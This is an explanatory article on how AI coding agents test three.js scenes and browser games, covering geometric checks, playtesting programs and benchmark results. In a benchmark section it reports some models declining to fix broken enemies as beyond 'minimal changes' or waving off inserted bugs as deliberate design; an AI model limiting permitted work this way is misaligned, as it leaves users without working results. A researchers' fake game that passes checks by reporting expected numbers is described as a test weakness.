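OpenAI used the skill for Voxel Velocity, a three.js kart racer with eight maps. *Introducing the Codex app* reports that Codex built and tested the game from one initial prompt, using more than 7 million tokens, about seven times what Karpathy allowed. One game cannot show how much the instructions helped.

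Two runs may not match pixel for pixel, even with a fixed seed and clock. The three.js project had this problem when it began automatically comparing screenshots of its examples, as the developer munrocket reported in *Automatic regression testing with CI* (2020). Two of ten early runs failed, although the tests controlled both time and randomness. After a fix, one in ten still failed on one testing service and none failed on another. Results also differed between graphics chips, and the project eventually stopped testing some examples that play video. An agent should therefore compare pictures from the same machine and treat a tiny difference as a reason to look again.

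### Measuring the scene instead of looking at it

An agent can answer some visual questions by computing a number instead of looking at a picture. It first has to turn a general goal, such as "the house looks solid", into a condition that a program can test, such as "every window touches the wall".

Suppose a house has a flat front wall facing the viewer, and the agent allows a gap of 0.02 units between the wall and the back of a window. Three.js can put a bounding box round any object, which is the smallest box, aligned with the x, y and z axes, that contains it. The gap is the difference between two faces:

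```js
scene.updateMatrixWorld(true);
const box = name => new THREE.Box3().setFromObject(scene.getObjectByName(name));
const gap = box("window2").min.z - box("frontWall").max.z;
console.log("window2", gap.toFixed(2), gap <= 0.02 ? "ok" : "FLOATING");
```

If the wall's front is at z = 4 and the window's back is at z = 4.35, the program prints `window2 0.35 FLOATING`. The number is also the distance to move the window back. The agent should also check that the front of the window stands out from the wall, or a window buried inside the house would pass, and that the window lies within the wall's width and height.

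A check like this needs neither video nor screenshots. Whatever the reason Claude Opus 5 missed the floating windows in Karpathy's scene, the program contained the information needed to detect them.

Feet are a good case for measuring movement. When a person walks, each foot stays in one place while it carries weight, and the body passes over it. In a poor animation the foot slides. The agent can step through half a second in which the left foot is on the ground and record where it is:

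```js
const foot = scene.getObjectByName("bilboLeftFoot");
const track = [];
for (let k = 0; k <= 5; k++) {
  sceneTest.show(12 + k / 10, "side");
  track.push(foot.getWorldPosition(new THREE.Vector3()));
}
const slide = Math.hypot(track[5].x - track[0].x, track[5].z - track[0].z);
console.log("slide", slide.toFixed(2));
```

If the foot's x rises from 1.00 to 1.40 while its height and z stay the same, the program prints `slide 0.40`. The foot is moving at 0.8 units a second when it should be still.

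The body's speed helps explain why. A planted foot stays still only if the leg swings back, relative to the hips, as fast as the body moves forward. If Bilbo's body moves at 1.6 units a second, the leg swings back at only half the necessary speed, so the agent can halve his walking speed or lengthen his steps. If his body moves at 0.8, the leg doesn't swing back at all.

The check's weak point is deciding when the foot is planted. A program might count it as planted whenever it is within 0.02 units of the ground. But if Bilbo hovers slightly higher than that, the program finds no planted foot and reports no slide. It should also print how many steps it measured, and fail the walk if it measured none.

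### Where bounding boxes fail

A bounding-box test works for a flat wall parallel to one of the axes, but it fails for the turf dome from the earlier example. The dome's box reaches z = 5 even at the corners, where there is no turf.

The correct window has its back face at (3, 1, 3.9). Its front is well short of z = 5, the front of the box, so the test rejects it as buried. The faulty window has its back face at (3, 1, 5), exactly on the front of the box. The gap is 0, so the test accepts it even though the window is floating.

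The agent should measure to the turf itself. Three.js has a tool called a raycaster, which follows a straight line from a point and reports the first surface it meets:

```js
const ray = new THREE.Raycaster();
const inward = new THREE.Vector3(0, 0, -1);
function gapBehind(point, wall) {
  const start = point.clone().addScaledVector(inward, -1);
  ray.set(start, inward);
  const hit = ray.intersectObject(wall, true)[0];
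  return hit ? hit.distance - 1 : null;
}
```

The line starts one unit in front of the window's back, because a line that starts inside the dome could miss the outer surface. For the faulty window, it starts at (3, 1, 6) and hits the turf at about z = 3.87, which leaves a gap of about 1.13 units between the window's back and the turf, far above the 0.02 allowed. A result of `null` means the window has no wall behind it. For a window that faces sideways, `inward` has to point from the window's front to its back.

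Because three.js draws the dome with flat polygons that lie slightly inside a perfect sphere, subtracting the radius from a window's distance to the centre doesn't give its exact distance from the turf. With 16 sides round the dome's circumference, the middle of each side is about 0.1 units inside the sphere, five times the permitted gap. A window placed using this formula could float in front of the visible turf.

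The agent should also measure each window at its centre and all four corners, because if a flat window one unit square touches a true sphere of this size at its centre, its corners are about 0.05 units off the surface. It should then sink the frame a little into the turf.

Measurements reveal only the faults that someone thought to measure. Ricouard describes a house in which Astra checked door openings, wall connections and sample routes, but he stresses that these checks did not replace looking at the pictures. For example, part of the bowl of a steel kitchen sink was flat but looked pinched, because the values that control how light falls on the surface were wrong. A distance check would have missed this, but a close-up picture revealed it.

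### How Claude Fable 5 tested Raccoon Heist

Four days after Karpathy published his scene, Claude Fable 5 used several of these techniques without being asked to test its work. *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the prompt, the test code and the results.

In 2022 Willison used one early OpenAI model to describe an invented game about thieving raccoons and another to make a picture of it. On the fourth anniversary he gave Claude Fable 5 both images and asked it to build the game in 3D for browsers and phones. The model ran in the web version of Claude Code and could use an OpenAI image generator for textures. Willison told it to work independently, make the game fun and publish its progress often.

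The player is a raccoon who collects loot from gardens at night and carries it back to a dumpster while avoiding guards. Once the agent had built a basic version, it opened the game with Playwright and took screenshots at desktop and phone widths. It noticed that the raccoon was invisible at phone width and fixed the problem.

Later the agent added a guard dog, which appears from the third night. The dog wanders about, follows the player's scent from up to 12 units away and gives up once the gap reaches 17. To test this by ordinary play, the agent would have had to reach the third night and then find the dog. Its script used a test hook instead:

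```js
const d = window.__rh.dog;
window.__rh.teleport(d.x + 6, d.z);
```

This puts the player six units from the dog, well within range. The script waited two seconds, then printed the dog's data, the player's position and the game state as JSON, a standard text format. Three seconds later, it printed the dog's data and the game state again and saved a screenshot. The agent wrote in its notes that the dog wandered, tracked the player and caught him.

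The screenshot is less clear, because it shows the raccoon overlapping the dog but has a message that the guard caught him. According to the notes, the game now has separate messages for guards, headlights and the dog. Either a guard got there first or the agent took the screenshot before it had separated the messages. A readout of the cause of each capture would have settled this. The script also waited in real time, so how far the chase had got depended partly on how smoothly the browser ran.

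In its closing summary, the agent reported two more bugs it had found through testing. One made the picture twice as large as it should have been on real phones. Phone screens fit two or more physical pixels along each side of a web page's layout pixel, and this number is called the device pixel ratio. Three.js can draw the extra pixels for sharpness and then set a display size so that the picture still fits the page. A line elsewhere in the game's code erased that display size.

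On a phone 390 layout pixels wide with a pixel ratio of 2, three.js draws a picture 780 pixels wide. Unless the code sets a display size, the browser shows the picture at 780 layout pixels, twice the width of the screen. In a desktop window of the same width with a ratio of 1, both widths are 390 and nothing looks wrong. Narrowing a desktop window to phone width does not change the ratio, so the bug could not appear in the agent's phone-width screenshots.

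Playwright can simulate the pixel ratio with its `deviceScaleFactor` setting, and the test can then compare the displayed width of the picture with the width of the page. HyperFrames recommends fixing the ratio at 1 for consistent stills. That is sensible for most rounds, but it hid this bug, so one round should use 2 or 3. In another project, Willison saw Claude Fable 5 take this sort of measurement on its own. It added code to a page to report the pixel ratio and the widths of a text box, and a small server saved the numbers to a file for the model to read.

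The other bug was on the screen that appears when the player wins a night. The star rating had accidentally picked up the style of the title screen's stars, which covered the whole screen, so an invisible layer lay over the "next night" button and intercepted every tap. The button would have looked normal in a still image. A script can expose the bug by tapping the button and checking whether the night number changes, or by calling the browser function `document.elementFromPoint`, which returns the topmost element at a given point.

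The game still had visible faults. On a desktop, the title picture is cropped to its top third, so the raccoon is missing, and Willison suspected that the trash can's metal texture was not applied correctly. He called the result an impressive starting point from one prompt but a mediocre game, too easy and rather boring. He thought GPT-5.6 Sol made a significantly better game from the same prompt. State readouts and screenshots had helped the agent make the game work, but it had no comparable way to test whether the game was fun.

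### Recovering a machine part from a drawing it could not view

An agent can also measure a picture when it has no access to the program that produced it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives an example from Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult tasks for agents. Claude Opus 5 had to rebuild a machine part in FreeCAD, an engineering design program, from a drawing that the test deliberately gave it no way to view directly.

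The model wrote an image-analysis program to extract the part's geometry from the raw pixels, then used the result to reconstruct the whole part. Anthropic reports that the model succeeded repeatedly, while no competing model with the same setup did so in five attempts. Anthropic chose this example for a product launch, so it shows the model's capability but not its typical performance.

A technical drawing is easier to analyse than a shaded landscape because it normally has sharp lines on a plain background. In three.js, the agent can make a landscape much easier to analyse by drawing each object in one flat colour, without lights or textures. If the turf is pure green, the window pure red and everything else black, a short program can find the gap beside the misplaced window by looking for black pixels between green and red in the side view. This requires no judgement about what a hobbit's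 house should look like.

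## Checking interactive work by playing it

Checking an animated story at a list of times is enough, but this doesn't work for a game, because many faults appear only after the player takes a particular action. A person or a program has to play the game to find them.

### A pinball table that looks right

One person who commented on Karpathy's scene tests models with the prompt "create a pinball game" and says that even leading models usually fail. They include all the right parts but arrange them so that nobody can play. A wall may block the launch chute, the flippers (the levers that knock the ball back up) may pivot the wrong way, or a gap may let the ball fall off the bottom out of the flippers' reach. Claude Opus 5 was the first model the commenter saw succeed from a single prompt, although the harness ran the model more than once. It is unknown whether the agent played the game before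 it finished.

A screenshot may show the blocked chute, but a flipper that pivots the wrong way looks normal until someone presses the key. The gap can be even harder to find, because the ball has to bounce toward it first, which may take dozens of launches.

Nobody can try every sequence of flipper moves. Each flipper is either up or down, so the player has four options at any moment. At ten choices a second, three seconds of play allow 4³⁰ sequences, which is more than a billion billion. Most of them have the same result, since a flipper matters only when the ball is near it. The difficulty is choosing the few that produce a new result.

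### Three ways to playtest

The cheapest method is a fixed script, which sends inputs that someone chose in advance and checks the result. Suppose the pinball game has a test hook that advances the clock and reports positions, with y increasing up the table. This script tests the left flipper:

```js
const tip = () => page.evaluate(() => pinballTest.state().leftFlipperTip.y);
const rest = await tip();
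await page.keyboard.down("ArrowLeft");
await page.evaluate(() => pinballTest.advance(0.1));
console.log("left flipper", (await tip()) > rest ? "ok" : "WRONG WAY");
await page.keyboard.up("ArrowLeft");
```

If the tip moves from y = 1.0 to y = 0.4, the script prints `WRONG WAY`. A similar script can launch the ball and check that it leaves the chute. Neither script will reveal the gap at the bottom unless its author happened to choose a launch that sends the ball there.

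An agent can instead write a play program, which reads the state and chooses the next input by a rule. For pinball, the rule might be to raise a flipper whenever the ball is falling and less than one unit away. The program can play 200 balls without another call to the model and record where each one leaves the table. If 60 leave beside the left wall, too far from the flipper to hit, the agent has found the gap without knowing beforehand that it was there. But the program would not detect that the ball was drawn in the same colour as the table, because it reads the ball's position as a number. It can also react within a sixtieth of a second, so it may do well at a game that is too fast for people.

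The third method lets the model look at the screen and press the keys, so it can notice the invisible ball or a score panel that covers the flippers. However, the ball may cross the table before the model chooses a key. The harness can pause the game while the model thinks, but then the test no longer shows whether a person could react in time.

In *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on ten finished games, measuring how much of each game the methods reached and what they cost. They replayed prepared input recordings, let models choose each action after observing the game, and had GPT-6 Sol write programs to play the games. A model that chose its own actions made 20 decisions in each test situation, each covering 30 frames.

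They counted how many of the listed events happened, such as pushing a crate or opening a gate, and how many branches of the game the player entered. Depth is the furthest milestone the player reached, so reaching the third of four scores 75%.

| Who plays | Listed events | Branches | Depth | Minutes per game | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared recordings | 82.1% | 71.0% | 63.8% | 6.9 | 23,600 |
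| GPT-6 Sol, choosing each action | 83.9% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 16.1 | 1,001,900 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, choosing each action | 76.8% | 70.2% | 74.9% | 16.6 | 277,000 |
| Program by GPT-6 Sol | 80.4% | 73.0% | 69.3% | 10.2 | 201,300 |
| Program by GPT-6 Sol, with notes from earlier play | 83.9% | 78.1% | 75.9% | 11.6 | 234,800 |

GPT-6 Sol explored most when it chose every action itself, but one such playtest used as many tokens as Karpathy allowed for his entire scene. A play program written with notes from earlier sessions explored nearly as much with less than a quarter of the tokens, not counting those used to make the notes. In one puzzle game, the notes included a tip to change the direction of gravity when the ball was stuck at an edge. The recordings did well on listed events because they were made for those goals. With only ten games, differences of a point or two mean little.

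Going by the table, the better approach for a small project is to write a play program first and have the model play the work itself only in a few short sessions near the end, to look for things the program cannot read.

### Tests that pass when the game is broken

A fixed script is reliable only if the values it reads reflect what is actually in the game. Mao and colleagues showed this with a fast-food game from GameASG-Bench, a set of 47 browser-game tasks with automatic checks. They wrote a 219-line program that displays ten coloured blocks and a moving bar. It has no player, food or customers, but it reports the numbers the checks expect, and it passed all 20 checks. A real 803-line version of the game passed 19.

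They also altered only the picture in two working games, by turning everything grey, flipping the display so that characters seemed to move in the wrong direction, or covering the middle of the play area. None of the six altered games lost a point.

Playing the same two games revealed 19 problems that the checks had missed. In the fast-food game, the money in the vault never grew because the code rounded it in every frame. The check missed this because it required only that the balance was not negative. Another check collected food with a test-only movement command, so it missed that an ordinary player could not pick up food that appeared out of reach of the grill. An agent should use the real keys and buttons for at least one complete run, even if its test hooks offer a shortcut.

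Recorded inputs can also fail when the game works or has only a minor fault. A boxing game ran at 6.5 times normal speed on an idle machine and 0.6 times on a busy one, so a recording that had won by knockout during development later missed every punch. The fault was in the game's timing, but the result looked as if the punches didn't work. In a dungeon game, replacing old recordings with new ones raised the score from 49.42 to 61.06 out of 100 without any change to the game.

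### What Claude Opus 5 repairs when nobody lists the bugs

An agent that knows how to playtest may still not look for faults that nobody has mentioned. *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent study from August, tested this with 50 game levels that people had carefully reviewed. The researchers inserted 19 to 27 bugs into each level and gave it to every agent twice, with different prompts. One prompt listed all the bugs. The other listed only matters of taste, such as art choices, and included a warning that other strange behaviour remained, so the agent had to discover faults such as reversed controls, impassable obstacles and unplayable speeds itself.

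After the agent finished, a fixed script played the repaired game in a headless browser. The script controlled the clock, sent inputs and read the game's state. A repair counted only if it fixed the faulty behaviour without breaking related behaviour that had worked before.

The 17 combinations of model and harness scored within about 13 points of one another with the full list and within about 38 points without it. Without the list, Claude Opus 5's score dropped the least, by 7.6 points, and the score of Tencent's own Hy3 dropped the most, by 32.8.

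The study's main score counts only nearly complete repairs. For each whole number from 90 to 100, the researchers calculated the percentage of tasks in which the agent fixed at least that percentage of the bugs, and averaged the 11 results. An agent that fixes 19 of 20 bugs gets credit at six of the 11 levels, and one that fixes 17 gets none. Claude Opus 5 came first with 39.0, so it fixed every bug in at most 39% of the tasks.

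Some agents missed the hidden bugs entirely, but others noticed them and didn't fix them. Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed inserted faults as deliberate design, and its score on one level fell from 100 to 59.3 when it had no list. GLM 5.2 noticed that a game's enemies did not work but thought fixing them went beyond the "minimal changes" it should make, and its score fell from 100 to 26.9. A user can make agents less likely to leave known bugs unfixed by telling them to fix everything that stops the game from working and to report anything that might be intentional, such as Bilbo's vanishing.

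The same study had 15 models build 97 games from one prompt each. An agent found each expected feature in the code, then tried to trigger it in the running game. In 5.3% of the 43,081 checks, the feature was in the code but failed at least partly in play. More than half of these failures happened because the game crashed or did not load. For Claude Opus 5, the overall rate of such failures was 0.9%.

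Models scored 5.8 points lower on 3D games than on 2D ones. Completeness, which measures whether the required features worked, fell by 8.8 points, but visual quality fell by only 2.4. Better visual perception alone would therefore probably not raise 3D scores to the 2D level.

### From a playtest to a better game

GameXpert-Bench mostly measures finished work. Two later projects put playtesting inside the development loop, so that the results of one round guide the next.

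In *Recursive Game Creator*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the work among four roles in October. A Designer turns the user's request into a plan that includes tests, each with a scene, an input and an expected outcome. A Builder writes the game. A Player writes several play programs, some cautious, some quick and some more skilled, and records each run's states, actions, events, time and outcome. A Reviewer, a critic agent, uses these records and screenshots to compare the new version with the old one, without seeing the code or knowing which is newer. The harness keeps the preferred version, and the Designer receives a list of problems, each with a possible cause and a follow-up check.

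They used programs to play the games instead of having a model play from screenshots, because screenshots leave out legal moves and events, and calling a model for every action is slow. Running programs of different skill levels also gives a rough measure of difficulty. If a clumsy program wins as often as a careful one, the game probably does not reward skill. A test like this could have shown the agent that its raccoon game was too easy, as Willison later found.

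The researchers tested the method with GPT-6 Astra on 45 tasks from GameCraft-Bench, which scores recordings of complete games out of 100. One attempt without the method scored 71.26. With it, the games scored 72.70 after the first round and 77.89 after the third. Action games scored lower than the attempt without the method for the first two rounds and higher only in the third.

On GameASG-Bench, the number of tasks passed rose from 9 to 25 out of 47. But GPT-6 Astra passed 26 without the method at a higher reasoning setting. More reasoning may therefore raise the score as much as organised playtesting does, although their costs may differ.

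People played some of the games too. Over three rounds, average playtime rose from 1.5 to 12.4 minutes, and experts' scores for controls rose from 2 to 8 out of 10. All the expert scores are whole numbers, which suggests either rounding or very few experts.

In November, Mao and colleagues separated repairing a game from extending it. Their system, Play2Evolve, first uses play programs to look for places where the game breaks its original requirements. One agent judges the recordings, another traces each fault to the code or the artwork, and a builder prepares up to two repaired versions. A judge then compares recordings of the old and new versions, and the system keeps a repair only if they confirm it and nothing important has broken. Another stage then begins, in which an agent watches the repaired game and proposes something new, such as bonuses for planting certain defenders side by side.

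With GPT-6 Sol, the average score across all 140 GameCraft-Bench tasks rose from 50.81 for the first version to 54.45 after repair and 60.05 after one round of extension. Twelve people rated clips from 30 of the games, and the overall rating rose from 2.38 to 3.67 out of 5. They did not play the games, so their ratings are weak evidence of how the games feel to play. The three stages used about 8.9 million tokens per game, nearly nine times Karpathy's budget.

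A rival method, Play2Code, also tests games by playing them, but scored only 52.46 with the same number of tokens. How an agent uses its findings therefore seems to matter a great deal. In a smaller comparison, further repair raised the score from 56.59 to just 56.63, while proposing new goals with the same resources raised it to 58.21. This result is somewhat uncertain because the paper reports identical starting scores for this 15-game comparison and a 10-game study.

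The scores also depend heavily on the setup. When Mao and colleagues ran Recursive Game Creator with a different model on ten tasks, it scored 33.29, far below the 77.89 its developers report. Neither project includes a version that uses the same number of tokens without playing the game, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from playtesting.

### Can a model test a game that it plays badly?

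Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University (NYU) who studies AI in games, has pointed out the paradox that language models can write a playable game from one prompt but cannot play one. After adapting a seven-year-old game-playing benchmark for them, he said, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them," as quoted in NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

He explains the difference by calling coding a "well-behaved game" with clear rules, according to Feedbagel's summary of the interview, *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*. A player of an unfamiliar video game has to adapt and make decisions in real time. He does not think the weakness is limited to language models, since no AI can yet take whatever new game it is given and play it well.

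NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* describes the limits of the older methods. Systems that learn by trial and error may need millions of games and can fail when just a colour changes. Systems that plan ahead, like those for chess, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games do not provide.

An agent testing its own work avoids much of this difficulty. It has the source code, so the game is not new to it. It can also advance the clock as fast as the computer allows, which gives it the simulation that planning needs. It can write a program to play the game, which turns playing into coding, which Togelius agrees models do well. In Recursive Game Creator, 48 runs of such programs reached 97.1% of the map squares in a shooting game, including the insides of buildings.

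Togelius's argument still applies, despite these results, when the agent has to judge whether a person could learn a game, react to it in time and enjoy it. The tests often start a player near the goal, tell it what to look for, and count reaching an event as success, however well it plays. GPT-6 Sol reached 83.9% of the listed events under those conditions, which is useful for finding bugs but is not skilled play.

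### Two card games without graphics

Better vision would not remove every fault, as an experiment from March 2026 shows. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, published a researcher's attempt to have Claude Opus 4.6 recreate two card games as text. The games were Slay the Spire, in which the player fights monsters with a growing deck, and Balatro, which is based on poker hands. Both are turn-based and have well-defined rules. In a text version, an agent can read everything the player sees.

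The agent worked in a simple loop with internet access. The researcher removed most characters, starting decks and long-term rewards from the requirements, then played each of the two resulting games for about two hours. Both were mostly playable, and he estimated that writing one himself would have taken two to eight weeks. The runs cost about $20 and $6.

Many of the remaining faults depended on a particular action or combination. The Slay the Spire shop let the player remove two cards in one visit, which the real game forbids. Slimes split at the wrong time, and an item that should have let the player choose three cards to transform did nothing. In Balatro, one voucher is supposed to guarantee that a pack contains the player's most-used type of planet card, but it made every card in the pack that type.

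A test can catch the shop fault by removing one card and trying to remove another. But someone has to know the rule, reach the shop with enough money and think to try twice. The voucher requires owning one item and then buying another. The text on the screen matched what the program had done.

Even without graphics, some of the faults were in the layout. The connections between places on the Slay the Spire map were unclear, and some Balatro card descriptions could not be read in full. The researcher discarded the first Balatro attempt because its interface was too awkward, wrote clearer requirements and ran the agent again. He also blamed his own instructions for some missing features.

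The agent used 26 million tokens for Slay the Spire and 4.4 million for the second Balatro attempt, out of 60 million allowed, so it had budget left. More testing might have revealed some of the faults, but it is unknown how much the agent played its own games.

In July, the researcher examined the Slay the Spire version again and found more problems that a player might notice only after playing for a long time, or only if they had played the original. He thinks models' work often looks good at first and worse with every closer look, while first impressions of human work are more reliable. Anyone judging an agent's game should therefore play well past the opening and try things that a sensible player would not.

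### What Willison contributed to the games he enjoyed

Claude Opus 5.5 does better at making games fun, judging by the four that Willison enjoyed in October. His role in making them varied from game to game.

He contributed least to Tree Appreciator, in which the player spots the differences between two computer-generated trees. He sent one prompt from his phone, asking for a three.js game and telling the model to think hard about making it fun and beautiful. Willison reports that the model worked for 3 hours and 7 minutes. He made no further requests, so whatever made the game enjoyable came from that prompt and the model's work.

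Emberwick, a fantasy village that the player explores with companions, took several rounds. After looking round the first version, he complained that the land was flat and asked for basements joined by a tunnel and a mountain cave with a sleeping troll.

While working on Battle Drones, a strategy game in which two sides build robot armies, Willison told the model to "Make it a LOT more fun", and the result became the game's fourth version. He was somewhat embarrassed that it worked. He didn't specify what was wrong, so the model had to decide what was dull and what to change. But Willison judged that the earlier version was not fun enough, and he decided when the new one was.

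He thinks GPT-6 Astra can build games but has a weaker sense of fun, though he did not compare them systematically. His experience suggests that a model can now make sensible design choices without being able to measure enjoyment. But because he chose which games to write about, his experience does not show that the model can tell a good result from a disappointing one.

Spawn, an online game world that users change by writing prompts, relies on its users to find faults after release. Willison quotes Jacob Sansbury, who is building it, as saying that when a user runs into a bug, the game's AI character reports it to an agent, which decides whether it needs fixing. The user usually gets the fix within an hour. The agents use more than $3 million of tokens a month. Willison doubts that the approach would suit software where mistakes are more serious.

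## Why agents miss defects that their screenshots show

Two days after he published the raccoon game by Claude Fable 5, Willison gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, describes a much better game, in which three raccoons steal a golden sardine from a museum, with one obvious fault. A black eyeball with a white pupil, about four times the size of the raccoon's body, hung over each raccoon's head.

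The agent had reviewed screenshots while it worked but still delivered a game in which the raccoons had huge black spheres on them. Willison asked why the spheres were there, then wrote "Fix it", and the agent fixed the problem.

A tight budget is an unlikely explanation. The session lasted 52 minutes and would have cost $23.28 at list prices, more than twice what Karpathy allowed. The fault was also large enough to see. The model ran in its Ultra mode, which makes heavy use of sub-agents (other model instances that each do part of the work), so more than one instance had a chance to detect it. But Willison doesn't say whether the spheres were in the pictures the agent reviewed. The agent may have taken its last picture of a raccoon before it broke the eyes.

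### Finding out why an agent missed a fault

An agent that takes screenshots can still deliver work with a visible fault for four reasons. The screenshots may not show the fault, or the agent may not notice it in them. The agent may also notice the fault but consider it acceptable, or try to fix it and fail. These problems need different remedies. For example, extra camera angles won't help if the agent sees a floating window and thinks it is a style choice.

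To find out why an agent missed a defect, someone who knows about the defect should first look through the screenshots at the size the model received. This works only if the harness keeps them. The test script shown earlier reuses file names, so each round overwrites the last. Saving each round's screenshots in a separate folder avoids this.

If no picture shows the fault, the cameras or the timing were wrong. If one does, the transcript just after the agent opened that picture shows how it responded. If the agent wrote that the windows "stand out nicely from the wall", it saw the gap between the windows and the wall and accepted it. If it wrote that the windows float and changed their coordinates, but the next picture still shows the gap, the repair failed. Viewing the pictures in order also shows whether a later change undid a successful repair.

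The transcript may not mention the fault at all. The agent then probably didn't notice it, although models don't write down everything they take in. A further test is to give the picture to a fresh instance of the same model, without the code or the history, and ask increasingly pointed questions:

1. What does this picture show?
2. Is anything wrong with the raccoon?
3. What is the black object above the raccoon's head?

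If the model identifies the sphere only when asked the third question, it can see the sphere but doesn't pick it out unprompted. If it fails the third question too, the problem is its vision.

The third question gives away the answer, and some models will describe things that are not there, so the tester should also ask it about a picture of a normal raccoon. A commenter on Karpathy's scene tried several models on *Where's Waldo?* pages, which hide one character in a crowd. The best models answered that they couldn't find him, and the worst confidently pointed to a lookalike.

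Willison's question was pointed in this way because it named the object and its location. The agent repaired the eyes once it knew about them, so it probably failed earlier, at photographing, noticing or judging the spheres.

Another commenter had a model write code for shadows, then sent it screenshots in which the shadows were detached from their objects or had dark speckles. The model fixed these defects and later cut its code from more than 1,500 lines to about 350. Here too, a person had already found the defects, and his choice of screenshots showed the model where they were.

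### What probably went wrong in Karpathy's scene

Neither The Decoder nor InternetUA includes the screenshots or the model's notes from the Tolkien run, so any explanation of a particular fault has to be inferred from the finished scene.

A screenshot can show the floating windows. Viewers noticed them while watching the scene, so the scene's camera presumably shows them floating at some point. If Claude Opus 5 took screenshots through that camera across the whole story, at least one probably showed the defect, but perhaps none did if it mostly captured the opening view.

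Movement may have made the gap easier for viewers to notice. If the camera starts 20 units in front of the turf dome's centre and slides 5 units sideways without turning, a window on the turf moves about 359 pixels across a full-HD picture. The misplaced window, more than a unit closer to the camera, moves 386. In a video, the misplaced window would visibly slide across the wall behind it. Two stills contain the same 27-pixel difference, but the model would have to compare them closely to find it.

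The most likely explanation for the windows is therefore that a screenshot showed the gap and the model didn't notice it. It is less likely that the model noticed the gap and accepted it, since nothing in the story calls for windows in mid-air. The model may also have tried to fix the windows and failed, or run low on tokens and left them for later.

The cubes are different because, if they are insects, the model almost certainly chose the shape itself as a simple stand-in for wings and bodies. It would then have recognised them in a screenshot and had no reason to flag them as a defect. Any fault in how they flutter is probably among the defects that no screenshot showed.

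Bilbo's vanishing was probably deliberate too, so the model would have accepted what it saw. A reviewer who knew the book might have objected on story grounds, but better vision would not have led to that objection.

### How often models notice a fault in a picture

Claude Opus 5 may have overlooked the floating windows even though it had a picture of them. In *RefGlitch-Bench*, Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026) tested how well models spot faults that are clearly visible in a picture, so the camera angle could not explain a miss. They altered a free demonstration game, a third-person shooter, to switch five kinds of fault on and off: missing parts, objects that pass through each other, floating objects, broken surface textures and wrong lighting. They chose 500 pictures with a fault and 500 without.

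GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, found the fault in only 34% of the faulty pictures. In one picture, a robot was missing an arm. GPT-5 checked the robot's feet, the railings, the textures and the light, and concluded that "all geometry is present". An agent's report that it found no defects in a screenshot is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

The researchers also showed the models a second picture from the same video, with a similar view but without the fault. With this reference, GPT-5 detected the missing arm, and its overall detection rate rose to 64%. The false-alarm rates in the table are estimates based on the published precision and detection rates.

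| Model | Faults found, picture alone | Faults found, with clean reference | False alarms, picture alone | False alarms, with clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 64% | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 61% | 98% | 26% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 76% | 4% | 30% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 23% | 45% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38% | 63% | 21% | 37% |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from December 2025, found almost every fault when it had a reference, but it reported faults in most of the clean pictures too. It seems to have treated ordinary differences between a picture and its reference as errors. An agent that acted on every fault it reported would use much of its budget changing things that were fine.

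The reference has to match. An unrelated picture made almost no difference to GPT-5 and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's detection rate from 28% to 11%. Yu and colleagues chose the matching references by hand, which an agent working alone can't do. They also tried automatically using the most recent earlier frame that the model had judged clean, and GPT-5 found 48% of the faults that way. But a fault the model overlooks in one frame then becomes part of the reference for the next.

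A new scene may never have had a correct version to compare against. If the windows floated from the first draft, every earlier screenshot shows them floating too. Earlier screenshots are more useful for catching faults that appear partway through. If the raccoons' eyes were normal in an early build, comparing a screenshot of it with the latest one would have made the spheres hard to miss. A user who checks in during a long run can help by approving a set of stills for the agent to use as its reference.

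Some published scores are much higher. On VideoGameQA-Bench, a set of tests for game quality assurance (QA), GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, judged 82.9% of images correctly. But *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that the images come from public sources and mostly show obvious glitches. Professional testers often deal with subtler ones and may have to watch a nine-second clip several times to find the bug.

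*How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (Lu, Senchenko and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, on ordinary test footage from the games company Electronic Arts. The model judged 19,738 frames taken from 41 hours of automated play in a first-person shooter. On average, 72% of its verdicts were right, and half the frames it flagged contained a real bug. It flagged 2,002 frames, few enough for a person to review.

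Many of these finds needed little visual judgement. In a sample of 1,000 results, 47% were error messages that the test system had printed on the screen, 19% were faults in surfaces and rendering, and 6% were faults in animation and effects. These percentages cover only what the model found, so they don't show which kinds of fault it missed most. But they give agents another reason to read the browser's log as text and keep screenshots for faults that leave no message.

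The earlier retrieval study, on the same shooter, suggests how much it helps to know what to look for. The model correctly chose the frame that showed a bug 89% of the time when it had a written report of that bug. The task was easier, because every clip contained a bug and the model only had to find the best frame. Still, the result fits the raccoon case, where the agent dealt with the spheres as soon as someone described them.

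An agent that has to play the game must also reach a bug before it can notice it. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested models on 30 games with 124 bugs that people had confirmed. Each model acted in several rounds and kept notes between them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found the most bugs, 60 of the 124 (48.39%). That score doesn't separate the bugs it never reached from those it reached but overlooked.

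None of these tests included Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and probably better at this. The raccoons show that GPT-5.6 Sol could still deliver a game with a fault that a person sees at once, but one game isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

### Reviewing its own work or asking a critic

An agent is poorly placed to judge a scene it built. After writing code that places a window on a wall, it expects to see one there. A critic agent, a separate model instance that judges work it did not make, can look at the picture without that expectation. This is a plausible reason to use a critic, but it doesn't guarantee that the critic will notice a defect. GPT-5 missed the robot's arm even though it had not built the robot.

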